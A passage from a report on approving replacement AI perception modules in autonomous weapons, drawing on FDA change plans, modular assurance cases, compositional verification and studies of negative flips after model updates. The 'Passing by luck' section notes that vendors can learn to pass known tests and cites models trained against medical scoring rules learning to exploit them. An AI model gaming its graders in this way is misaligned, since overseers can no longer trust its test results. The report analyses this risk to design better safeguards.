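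The "modification protocol" covers data, retraining, testing and release. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and tests on data that its developers have never seen, generally from different sites than the training data. It compares the new version with the original device and the latest released version. If the new version fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it records the failure and does not release the change. The protocol also covers how the maker will inform users and monitor the device. The FDA asks whether there are criteria for going back to an earlier version.

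The "impact assessment" weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect each other and what they do in combination.

The FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices:

| Device | Within the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that warns when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting instability before it starts |
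| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on new phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Using a thermal camera, or giving the software to patients directly |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to find more of them | Finding collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a planned group of patients | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |

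The X-ray software needs a new submission because its plan did not include finding collapsed lungs, even though it finds them as accurately as misplaced tubes. By the same logic, the example aircraft could not start attacking radars just because it recognised them well. In the ventilator case, the maker had listed the retraining in its plan but could not follow the test protocol, so the advance approval no longer applied.

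If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission. The Pentagon could write similar limits into a contract, but its own officials would decide whether to enforce them.

Few makers of AI medical devices use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share in 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (one in six). The study that produced the lower figure blamed "unidentified barriers". There is little experience so far of how the plans work after approval.

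### An update to a lung scan reader

One published example is Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans to help diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second version keeps the original neural network and combines it with a new one that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses the first version.

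*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of Fibresolve on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease and correctly cleared 191 of the 217 who didn't, while the old one detected 34 and cleared 188. These gains are too small to distinguish from chance, but the plan required only that the new version meet the original targets and be no more than ten percentage points worse than the old one, and it did both. Some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Fibresolve.

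The case shows that a plan can cover a new type of network as well as retraining. But the margin was so wide that, in a large enough trial, a version that detected 32% of cases instead of 41% could have passed. On the example aircraft, a ten-point margin would let the share of false targets rise from 3% to almost 13%. A weapons program would need a much narrower margin, and therefore more test cases.

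### Cars and airliners

Two other industries approve changes partly in advance. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing software updates. The carmaker gives the software covered by a vehicle's approval an identification number, which the testing company UL describes as a record of the current configuration. For every update, including those a workshop installs by cable, the carmaker must assess whether the change affects the existing approval or requires an extension, according to the software company itemis. The regulation therefore relies on a sound process for sorting updates rather than a list of pre-approved changes. DO-297, which the aviation standards body RTCA published in 2005, deals with airliners whose programs share computers. Engineers can get acceptance in steps, first for a computer module, then for a program that runs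 on it, then for the combined system and finally for its installation in the aircraft. If they replace one program, they can reuse the accepted evidence about the others, but they must analyse the effect of the change and show that the installed system still works.

The European Union's AI Act also exempts planned changes from reassessment. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but not if the provider defined the change during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the act doesn't specify how detailed the definition has to be. A weapons plan with the same gap would be nearly worthless, because permission for "improvements to the perception module" would cover almost any replacement.

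### Which claims survive a new module

Officials can approve a plan more easily if they can see which parts of the original safety argument a change would affect. Engineers can show this in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In the early 2000s, Tim Kelly of the University of York developed a modular approach, in which each module has its own argument and a statement of the assumptions about other modules on which that argument rests. When a module changes, engineers check those statements and re-examine only the arguments whose assumptions no longer hold.

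For the example aircraft, a new perception module would affect some of the main claims as follows:

| Claim | After a new perception module |
|---|---|
| The flight software can recover from a stall | Stands |
| The planner applies the attack rule as written | Stands |
| The weapon lock blocks attacks outside the search area | Stands, if the lock has its own source of position |
| The backup turns away from the no-fly line in time | Stands, if the backup has its own computer; otherwise engineers must measure the new module's processing load |
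| The tracker estimates positions accurately enough | Engineers must check that the new detections are as precise as the old ones |
| The training images represent the vehicles in the search area | Engineers must argue it again |
| An object that scores above 0.90 for five seconds is almost certainly a launcher | Engineers must argue it again |
| The aircraft distinguishes launchers from civilian vehicles well enough for its approved use | Engineers must argue it again |

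Only half of these claims hold, and two of those hold only under a condition. The last claim in the table is the reason for much of the testing. Engineers must also repeat any simulations of how often the planner attacked buses, because those simulations used the old module's scores.

A method called AMLAS helps with the claims that engineers must argue again. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument:

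1. Engineers define the learned component's role and the safety requirements that the wider system places on it.
2. They turn these into requirements they can measure, such as a 3% limit on false targets, in dust as well as clear air.
3. They show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. They justify how they trained the model.
5. They verify the model on data kept from its developers.
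6. They integrate it into the system and test it there.

If the vendor only retrains the perception module, the work from the first two stages may still hold, and engineers repeat the other four. New netting could mean repeating the second stage too, because the old requirements may not cover netting. A change plan could include the argument for each stage, with gaps for the new evidence, so that officials judge the reasoning once and the test team supplies new results for each update.

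Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed something similar for the Pentagon in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They work at the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, the research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University. Under their framework, a program writes its rules for handling modifications before it fields the system. They expect retraining to be a common modification. The program must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies a new risk. They also want one argument to cover safety, security, performance and law, because separate offices now make developers repeat tests or write several versions of the same report. This could save time on the example aircraft, which needs six kinds of decision.

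The framework leaves each program to set an acceptable level of risk and define a "major" change. The hardest question is whether a given retraining is major, and the framework lets programs record their answer but gives them no method for reaching it. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programs would need more detail to use the framework, and their paper does not work through an example of a replaced module.

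### What defence ministries have adopted

The Pentagon has promised several parts of such a scheme. According to Hastings, the November 2025 acquisition memorandum calls for "persistent" test environments, which programs could keep using instead of building new ones, and for accredited pipelines that allow continuous updates to fielded systems. Where safety permits, similar components would share common standards, so a detector that had passed tests for one aircraft might need fewer tests for another. Acquisition executives may modify systems within certain limits without complete recertification. Once officials have written those limits, they could serve as a list of permitted changes.

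US weapons policy leaves room for an update plan, since officials could word the first senior approval to cover a range of future versions. Setting the tests and legal questions in advance could also speed up the testing and legal reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires after a change. Both would still be required unless the Pentagon amended the directive.

Britain's main policy on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It calls for adopting AI "at pace" while assuring Parliament and the public that the ministry is doing so safely. AGORA's summary lists rules on ethics, quality, safety, security and assurance throughout an AI system's life, but doesn't mention approving updates in advance. Each major part of the ministry now has a senior officer responsible for compliance with its AI principles, according to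 UK Defence Journal. Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) examines practical difficulties in applying JSP 936, which PulseAugur, a research aggregator, takes as a sign that assurance methods need more work.

No weapons program is publicly known to have used a pre-approved change plan in 2026. The case for such a plan therefore rests on experience with medical devices, few of which have one.

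### Passing by luck

A vendor that knows the test can learn to pass it without improving the module. Even without cheating, it can get a module approved by luck if it submits enough of them. Suppose a retrained module that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing. If the vendor submits 20 such modules and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 64%.

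Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this kind of selection misleads. In five collections of prediction tasks, a program chose the best of several candidate updates and accepted it if it beat the current model on the same data. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates failed to beat the current model on new data. The failure rate was highest for the smallest apparent gains, reaching 38% to 64% when the gain was half a percentage point or less.

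The remedy was to test each update on data that had not been used to choose it, and to accept it only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeded a set minimum. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less in every collection. The models were small and worked on tables of data, so the exact rates may not apply to networks that process camera images. The method also rejects small gains that are real but uncertain, which is more acceptable when an update is a routine improvement than when it corrects a known fault.

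Small losses in performance can also add up over many updates, a problem that *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls "bio-creep". In its simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under approval rules that didn't control the error rate, while stricter rules limited it and still let most good changes through. The FDA's comparison with the original device is one protection against this.

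If an AI model grades the test results, vendors have another weakness to exploit. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), a review of AI judges in medicine, notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard for validating these judges. It also cites early evidence that models trained against medical scoring rules learned to exploit the rules. In a weapons pipeline, people could check a sample of the AI's grades.

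Even a test run honestly goes out of date. Recordings of uncovered launchers can't show whether a module finds launchers under netting, but replacing the recordings changes the test that officials approved. A plan can avoid this problem by specifying how testers collect images rather than which images they use. The FDA similarly asks makers how newer data will supplement or replace older data. But a 97% pass mark is harder to reach if the new images are more difficult, so testers should also run the old module on them.

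### Another company's module

The FDA's plans cover a manufacturer's changes to its own device. The manufacturer has described how it collects data and retrains the model, and it is legally responsible for following that description. US procurement policy is meant to allow a broader change, replacing one vendor's module with a competitor's. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that even in medicine a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". Fibresolve's new network was a large technical change, but the same company made it and trained it on the same group of patients as the old one.

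Supporters can answer that the Pentagon should own the plan and make every vendor pass the same tests. That would be fair to competitors, but the tests would have to make up for some of what reviewers knew about how the original vendor trained its module. A new vendor might have used training images from a different region, or none of buses seen from above, and a fixed test would reveal the gap only if it included the missing scenes. More cautiously, the Pentagon could fully review a new vendor's first module and then let that vendor retrain it under the plan. Vendors could still compete, but switching from one to another would take longer.

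### Enemies are not patients

An opponent who learns that the aircraft ignores buses may disguise launchers as buses. Such adaptation weakens the statistics behind the approval rules. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the standard methods of controlling errors over many updates work only if the data keep coming from the same source with the same pattern. Medical data also drift, as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients, but opponents change their behaviour on purpose and look for the cases that the tests missed.

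Medicine usually provides better feedback too. In the Fibresolve trial, doctors had examined surgical tissue from 94.7% of the patients, so they had strong evidence of the correct diagnosis. A weapons program often has much weaker evidence of what a missile hit, so it is harder to know when to restore the old version. The opponent may also have learned to deceive the old version.

A plan can partly allow for this by covering a class of changes, such as new camouflage, and requiring a team to invent disguises that no vendor has seen. It can also expire after a set number of months, or as soon as monitoring finds conditions that officials did not consider. But the more precisely a plan lists its permitted changes, the more easily an opponent can force the program to go beyond it. If new camouflage hid launchers from ordinary cameras, the best fix might be a thermal camera, and the program would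 need a new approval just when a quick replacement was most urgent.

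## Does evidence about a module carry over to the whole system?

Supporters of these views disagree about whether evidence about a module carries over to the whole system, how often replacements do harm, how much testing is enough, and who can check the results. A fixed safety boundary depends least on the evidence carrying over. Limited retesting and update plans depend on it most, because both would accept a new perception module largely on tests of that module.

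### Assumptions and guarantees

The standard method for reasoning from parts to a whole is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each module has a contract that states what it may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. If module A guarantees everything that module B assumes, engineers can derive a property of the pair from the two contracts without testing the modules together.

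In the example aircraft, the navigation module might guarantee a position error under six metres as long as it receives satellite signals or usable camera images. The tracker might guarantee that it adds no more than four metres. Together, these limits keep the total error under the ten metres that the planner requires. An engineer who replaces the navigation module then has to show only that the new one also keeps its error under six metres.

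*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, expresses this in logic. A contract pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G, and a run of the system satisfies it if G holds whenever A does (A ⇒ G). Since learned modules sometimes fail, each contract also has a probability that a run satisfies it. Suppose the navigation module breaks its contract in at most 1% of runs and the tracker in at most 2%. If the assumptions about the outside world always hold, the total error reaches ten metres in at most 3% of runs, whether or not the two modules tend to fail together.

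If the contract's assumption A is false, a run satisfies the contract whatever the module does. For example, a perception module whose contract assumes daylight cannot violate that contract at night, even if it mistakes buses for launchers. Someone therefore has to check separately that the assumption holds in the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

### Format and meaning

The guarantee for the navigation module is a number of metres. The equivalent for the perception module would be that it detects launchers, but nobody can fully specify what that means. A full specification would have to define a launcher in terms of pixels, from every angle and under every kind of netting, and a developer who could write one would have little need for a network that learns from examples. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) identifies this lack of specifications as a main obstacle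 to analysing such systems, because unit tests and modular design also depend on specifications.

The planner's side of the contract is also often missing. According to *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), research on driving software usually assumes ideal perception, so the resulting planners rely on an assumption that no perception module can meet.

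Interface standards such as A-GRA specify the format of a message more than its meaning. US law requires documentation of what each field means, but documenting a score as "the probability that the label is correct" doesn't make the score accurate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces do not preserve the semantics the contracts depend on.

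Confidence scores are the clearest case. A detector is calibrated if about 80% of the objects it scores at 0.8 have the right label. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, warns that calibration often breaks when conditions change and is difficult to restore without labelled data from the new conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that tuning a threshold on ordinary images does not guarantee how many objects the detector will miss in fog. With detectors that take written prompts, the wording alone can change the score. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of detection in agriculture, the same object could score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another.

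A detector's list of objects also has no score for places where it found nothing. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) describes this as a major safety gap for self-driving cars, whose planners treat such places as free. The example aircraft's planner does the same when it checks that no civilian vehicle is within 150 metres of the target. A module that finds launchers very well but misses cars would make that check unreliable, and the launcher score would not reflect the missed cars.

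The timing of a message can also change its meaning. In a real quadcopter landing, the flight software combined camera readings with position data from another sensor. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) found that the main source of perception error was a lack of synchronisation between the two. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a car detector trained on frames half a second apart. When it received ten frames a second, it gave parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 metres per second, because small errors in position looked like movement.

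Errors that persist across frames are the hardest to see in ordinary test results. Suppose a detector mistakes buses for launchers in 5% of frames. If the errors are independent, it makes the same mistake in three successive frames about once in 8,000 tries, and the example aircraft's five-second rule will filter out nearly all of them. If instead it misidentifies the same 5% of buses in every frame, the error rate per frame is the same, but the rule filters out none of the errors.

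Failing to detect an object can also affect the system after the object is detected again. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports highway tests in which the car ahead disappeared from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and so braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

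### A more accurate detector that does more harm

A detector can do better than another in testing and still make the weapon worse. In a hypothetical example, testers run two detectors on the same 10,000 objects, and the planning module acts on any object that scores 0.9 or more.

| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among all 10,000 objects | 800 (8%) | 500 (5%) |
| Objects that score 0.9 or more | 1,000 | 1,200 |
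| Wrong labels among those | 20 (2%) | 60 (5%) |
| Wrong labels among objects that score below 0.9 | 780 of 9,000 (8.7%) | 440 of 8,800 (5%) |

The new detector raises accuracy from 92% to 95% and still passes the conformance test, but the number of wrongful actions triples from 20 to 60. All of the improvement in accuracy is on objects that the planner ignores.

The new detector also produces 160 more correct actions (1,140 instead of 980), but these may not justify 40 more wrongful ones if the action is to fire a missile.

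The testers could have found this problem without flying the aircraft, by testing the detector alone and counting its errors above 0.9. But they would have needed to know the planner's threshold, and the result would not carry over to another aircraft whose planner acts at 0.7. Evidence about a module can therefore carry over to the whole system if the test measures what the next module uses.

The program may also be able to repair the new detector by rescaling its scores so that 0.9 again means a 2% error rate. This works only if the wrong labels tend to score lower than the right ones. If all 60 errors score 0.99, no threshold will remove them without also removing most of the correct detections.

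### From an error table to a taxiing aircraft

The best worked example of composition with a learned module is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a simple controller steers according to those estimates.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of errors. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it gave each answer:

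| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for the distance from the centre line and put both tables into a model of the controller and the aircraft's movement. A program then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray more than eight metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. The model shows which errors lead to which failures. For example, if the aircraft is heading right but the network reports that it is on the centre line and heading left, the controller steers further right, which takes the aircraft past the 35-degree limit.

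Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejected images on which the network was likely to be wrong. About 82% of the images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% on all the images. The calculated risk of system failure also fell, so improving the module made the whole system safer in this case.

The method suits replaceable modules because the error table is separate from everything else. For a new network, engineers would measure a new table and repeat the calculation, which took less than a tenth of a second. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that the test images are independent and representative and that conditions do not change afterwards. The model also draws a new error at every step, so it cannot represent errors that persist for ten seconds because the sun is low. When the researchers tried to allow for uncertainty in the table,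 they could not calculate more than four steps ahead within two hours.

In a follow-up, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) relaxed the assumption of constant conditions. They found that TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so an average of about 73% would not describe either condition accurately. They made a separate table for each condition and derived rules that limit the risk of failure even if nobody knows in what order the conditions will occur. An expert still has to list the conditions in advance and supply images of each, so the list will not include new camouflage that an opponent introduces later.

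With perception contracts, engineers set limits on how wrong the module may be instead of estimating how often it is wrong. The limits must be wide enough for the real module to stay within them, but narrow enough that the controller remains safe with any error inside them. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) used such contracts to establish when an aircraft could land safely by camera and when a drone could fly through a series of gates. It also identified conditions, such as a low sun, that could make the system unsafe. Watson and colleagues point out that contracts don't measure how safe the system is when the module breaks one.

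### Does better detection mean better driving?

Most of the experimental evidence comes from self-driving cars, because researchers can connect many detectors to the same driving software. Standard accuracy scores penalise a detector about as much for reporting a nonexistent car in a distant car park as for reporting one directly ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score that counts an error according to its effect on the planner. They compare the path a planner predicts from the detector's output with the path it predicts from the true objects. When their score and a standard one disagreed about a scene, human judges agreed with theirs 79% of the time.

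Human judges rated mistakes, however, rather than observing crashes. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested the connection to driving directly. They put 16 detectors into the same simulated car, with the same tracker and planner, and drove each over 36 routes. Average precision, a standard score that rewards finding objects and penalises false reports, had a correlation of 0.81 with driving quality and 0.90 with the number of collisions. The planner-centric scores they tested correlated less strongly, at 0.70 to 0.78 with driving quality and 0.65 to 0.77 with collisions. Scoring a detector on recorded data took about four minutes, while the driving test took three days.

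The correlation that Schreier and colleagues found is the strongest experimental support for relying on module tests. But they used only one planner, and half of their detectors had half as much training as the rest. A correlation across such a varied group is little help in choosing between two good detectors, which differ less.

Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, looked at individual decisions instead. Three clear detector upgrades reduced a braking controller's total loss, a score for braking too little or too much, by about a third, but 41% to 44% of the decisions they changed got worse. In one scene, running a detector at higher resolution revealed a bus it had previously missed, but the software wrongly placed the bus in the car's path and braked hard.

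The same improvement can also have opposite effects in different systems. Higher resolution changed the results of both a braking controller and a learned planner in 79 frames, and in 40 of these it helped one and harmed the other. Scores that depend on a planner therefore apply only to that planner, as *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) also cautions. However, Pham Cong and Ho scored single decisions and couldn't show that these scores predict what happens next. In simulations that continued for eight seconds, safety changed in 70 cases, but in the predicted direction in only 57% of them, which is consistent with chance.

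### When the car has to live with its decisions

In a closed-loop test, each decision changes what the system encounters next. Zhu and colleagues ran such tests in November 2026 with detectors that other teams had released. They corrected the detectors for a new car's cameras without retraining them, and connected each version to two planners. The results for one detector were:

| Input to the planner | Average precision | Collisions with a rule-based planner | Collisions with a learned planner |
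|---|---|---|---|
| Detector as released | 0.204 | 19.9% | 26.9% |
| Corrected detector | 0.405 | 12.7% | 27.2% |
| True positions of all objects | – | 6.9% | 29.5% |

Doubling the detector's score prevented more than a third of the collisions with one planner and none with the other, a learned planner. The learned planner collided slightly more often even when it received the true positions, so most of its collisions must have causes other than missed objects. It did benefit when another detector, which was originally very poor, was corrected. The correction raised that detector's average precision from 0.029 to 0.450 and reduced the planner's collision rate from 38.3% to 25.8%.

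These detectors scored poorly at first, partly because the new car's cameras were at a different height and took pictures at a different rate. One detector scored only 0.041 on a car with five cameras, even with the correct camera measurements. The interface contained the right information, but the network still relied on patterns it had learned from the original car. An Air Force program that moved a perception module from one aircraft to another might have the same problem.

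Zhu and colleagues also trained a planner further to raise its score on recorded drives. The score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but the planner's collision rate in closed-loop simulation rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. After the training, the planner began each path about 0.7 metres per second faster than the car was going. This error had little effect on the score, which was based on the whole path. But the car followed only the first half-second or so of each path before planning again, so it repeated the error at every step. The test used 90 short events, half of them chosen because the original planner had failed in them, so the rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

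Other comparisons of recorded tests with closed-loop driving give mixed results. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), one combined safety and progress score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results across eight driving systems, while simple position error had no significant correlation. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) reports weaker rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.66 for models that combine vision and language. The score with the 0.90 correlation belongs to the same family as the one that misled Zhu and colleagues, whose result may have differed because they trained their planner to maximise theirs.

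### Replacing one skill in a robot

The experiment closest to the decision a weapons program would face used simulated robot arms. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot with separately trained modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. In a task where two arms put a peg in a hole, one module succeeded in 88% of trials when tested alone, and none of the alternatives exceeded 32%. Including that module changed the success rate of the whole task by up to 52 percentage points.

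Qin and colleagues then asked whether testing only the new module would lead to the right decision about an update. Across 48 updates, the module test agreed with a reference result 75% of the time. Retesting the whole task also agreed only 75% of the time, partly because results from a limited number of trials are noisy. A mixed approach, which repeated the whole task only when the module results were close, agreed 81% of the time with half the testing effort of always repeating the whole task.

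The result supports module tests, but the task suited them because each module did one job with a clear measure of success, and failure at any stage could ruin the task. A perception module has no such measure unless someone decides which of its errors matter for planning. Even in the robot experiment, an easier substitute, measuring how differently the modules behaved, did not reveal which one mattered most.

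### When the action stays the same

A mathematical result from November 2026 gives precise conditions under which two different perception outputs lead to the same action. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, wanted to save computing power by examining only parts of an image in detail. To choose the parts, they inserted imaginary objects into the planner's input and noted where an object would change its action. They also examined the detected objects on which the current action depended. They proved that the planner then chooses exactly the same action as if it had examined the whole image in detail, under these conditions:

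- The detector reports the same objects in a part of the image as it would in the whole image.
- The examined parts include every real object that could change the action.
- Objects that are irrelevant one at a time are also irrelevant together.
- Removing objects on which the action doesn't depend leaves it unchanged, even if one more irrelevant object appears.

On real driving images, the actions matched in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames. The conditions on the planner hold exactly for certain simple planners, such as one that brakes for whichever object requires the most braking, but the conditions on the detector hold only approximately.

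The theorem is about saving computation, but it also suggests how to test a replacement. The tester could add imaginary buses and launchers to the example planner's input, find where they change the decision to attack, and compare the old and new perception modules in those places. This method suits the planner's ban on attacks with a civilian vehicle within 150 metres, because one vehicle is enough to stop an attack. It would not suit a rule that allowed up to three vehicles, because adding one vehicle to an empty area would change nothing. The test would therefore treat each vehicle as irrelevant, even though four together would stop the attack.

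Composition therefore works best when the next module uses a few measurable quantities and follows simple rules, and when engineers know the conditions in which the system will operate. A navigation module comes close to meeting these requirements as long as nobody is jamming it. The simple attack rule makes composition easier for the perception module, but an opponent has some control over the operating conditions.

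### Guarantees in the interface

An interface standard could make module evidence more useful if it included tested statistical guarantees as well as message formats. For the example aircraft's perception module, it might require the following:

- At most 3% of objects that score above 0.90 as launchers are something else.
- At most one bus in 1,000 keeps a false launcher score above 0.90 for five seconds.
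- The module misses at most one in 100 civilian vehicles within 150 metres of a launcher.
- Every message gives the time when the camera took the picture and arrives within 0.2 seconds.

Testers would have to confirm the first three figures separately for each listed condition, such as dusk, dust or netting, and state how certain each figure is. The planner's vendor would state which of these figures its module relies on. A new perception module could then replace the old one if it met the same guarantees, and a new planner could replace the old one if it needed no further guarantees.

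Researchers have developed partial methods for using evidence about a module to assess the whole system. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets statistical limits on perception error that vary with the system's state, since a detector may be much less accurate at long range than close up. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) derives a safety guarantee for a whole system from samples of its perception errors, then checks whether the guarantee still holds in the environment where the system will operate.

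An experiment could show whether such guarantees are good enough. Testers would combine several perception modules with several planners and predict from the guarantees alone how often each combination would attack the wrong target. They would then count these attacks in closed-loop tests, including tests in conditions not used to write the guarantees. If the predictions held, a program could justify replacing those modules without retesting the whole aircraft. If they held only in the conditions listed in the guarantees, the program would also need a reliable way to detect when the aircraft had left those conditions.

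## How often does a replacement cause new failures?

Weak evidence about a module matters more if replacements often break things that worked before. In civil AI, researchers who compare versions case by case regularly find that the new version fails where the old one succeeded, even when overall accuracy has improved. The public military record is mostly announcements that a replacement worked, plus a few accidents.

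### Negative flips

Suppose testers run the old and new versions of the example aircraft's perception module through the same 1,000 simulated scenarios. The old version fails 80 of them and the new one only 50, but 20 of those 50 are scenarios that the old version passed:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 900 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 50 | 30 |

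Each of the 20 is a negative flip, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on preventing such flips in image recognition, defined the negative flip rate as a share of all cases, which is 2% here. Some later studies divide by only the cases that the old version got right, which gives 20 out of 920, or 2.2%. The two figures differ much more when the old version got many cases wrong.

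If the old module fails 80 test cases and the new one fails 50, anywhere from 0 to 50 of the new module's failures could be negative flips, meaning cases the old module got right. A program that compares only the totals would treat all these replacements as equally good, but the difference matters to crews. They may have learned that the old module confuses buses with launchers at dusk, and stopped using the aircraft at that hour. If the new module has 20 negative flips, crews would know nothing about those 20 failures.

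### Measured rates

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in five updates of small, openly available language models. Each update replaced one release with a later one from the same family. They tested every pair on six sets of problems, so there were 30 comparisons, and accuracy rose in 29 of them. In all 30, the new model also got some problems wrong that the old one had solved:

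| Type of problem | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Old model's correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| Programming (MBPP) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |
| Multiple choice, many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
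| Multiple choice, advanced science (GPQA) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |

A small gain in accuracy can hide many new errors and many corrected ones. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, accuracy on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose by 2.1 points, or 63 questions. But the new model got 365 questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly, so it must have corrected about 428 of the old model's errors.

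Many of these flips are probably not lasting faults. Accuracy on the advanced science questions was close to the 25% that guessing would give, and a model that guesses will lose some of its lucky answers after almost any change. Flips were rarer where the old model was already accurate. In the same Qwen update, only 31 of 1,196 correct answers to school maths problems became wrong (2.6%). A perception module good enough to field should be closer to this second case, though language models are only a rough guide to image detectors. Even a 2.6% rate would be serious in a weapon. If the old module correctly ignored 1,000 buses, the new one would mistake 26 of them for launchers.

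Retesting the cases on which the old version was least confident can help testers find new failures, but how well this works depends on the task. Sheng and Lu compared answers that became wrong after an update with answers that stayed correct. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, the old model was less confident about the answer that became wrong in 74% to 84% of such pairs. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the figure was 44% to 64%, where chance would give 50%. Measures of how much the new model differed from the old one often worked better on code and harder maths, but none worked best for every update.

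They also tried keeping the old model as a backup and sending it the 10% of problems that looked most likely to flip. In three trials of measures that compare the two versions, this repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips. But the old model also brought back mistakes that the new one had fixed, so overall accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, by 1.8 points. The example aircraft could carry both versions of its perception module, but it would need a good rule for choosing between their outputs.

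All five updates came from developers improving their own models. A competitor's module could plausibly cause more flips, because the two vendors don't share training data or methods. Developers can reduce flips by training a new model to agree with the old one wherever the old one was right, but a competitor can do this only if it has the old module's outputs. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies a civilian version of this problem. It examines what happens to individual queries when an independently trained search component replaces the existing one, with no retraining to make the two compatible.

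*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that flips in image classification are most likely when developers add new categories. The extra categories can narrow the margin between the correct label's score and the scores of other labels, so even a confident, correct prediction may change. An update that teaches the example aircraft's perception module to recognise radars could therefore make it worse at telling launchers from buses, so testers need to repeat the launcher tests as well as test it on radars.

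### Operators who know the old version's mistakes

A replacement can also make people less effective. Suppose an operator must approve each attack, and the old module proposes 100 targets, half by day and half at night. It makes no mistakes by day and ten at night. The operator learns this, approves daytime targets quickly and checks the night ones carefully enough to catch all ten mistakes. A new module makes half as many mistakes, three by day and two at night, but an operator who keeps the old habits will approve three wrong targets instead of none.

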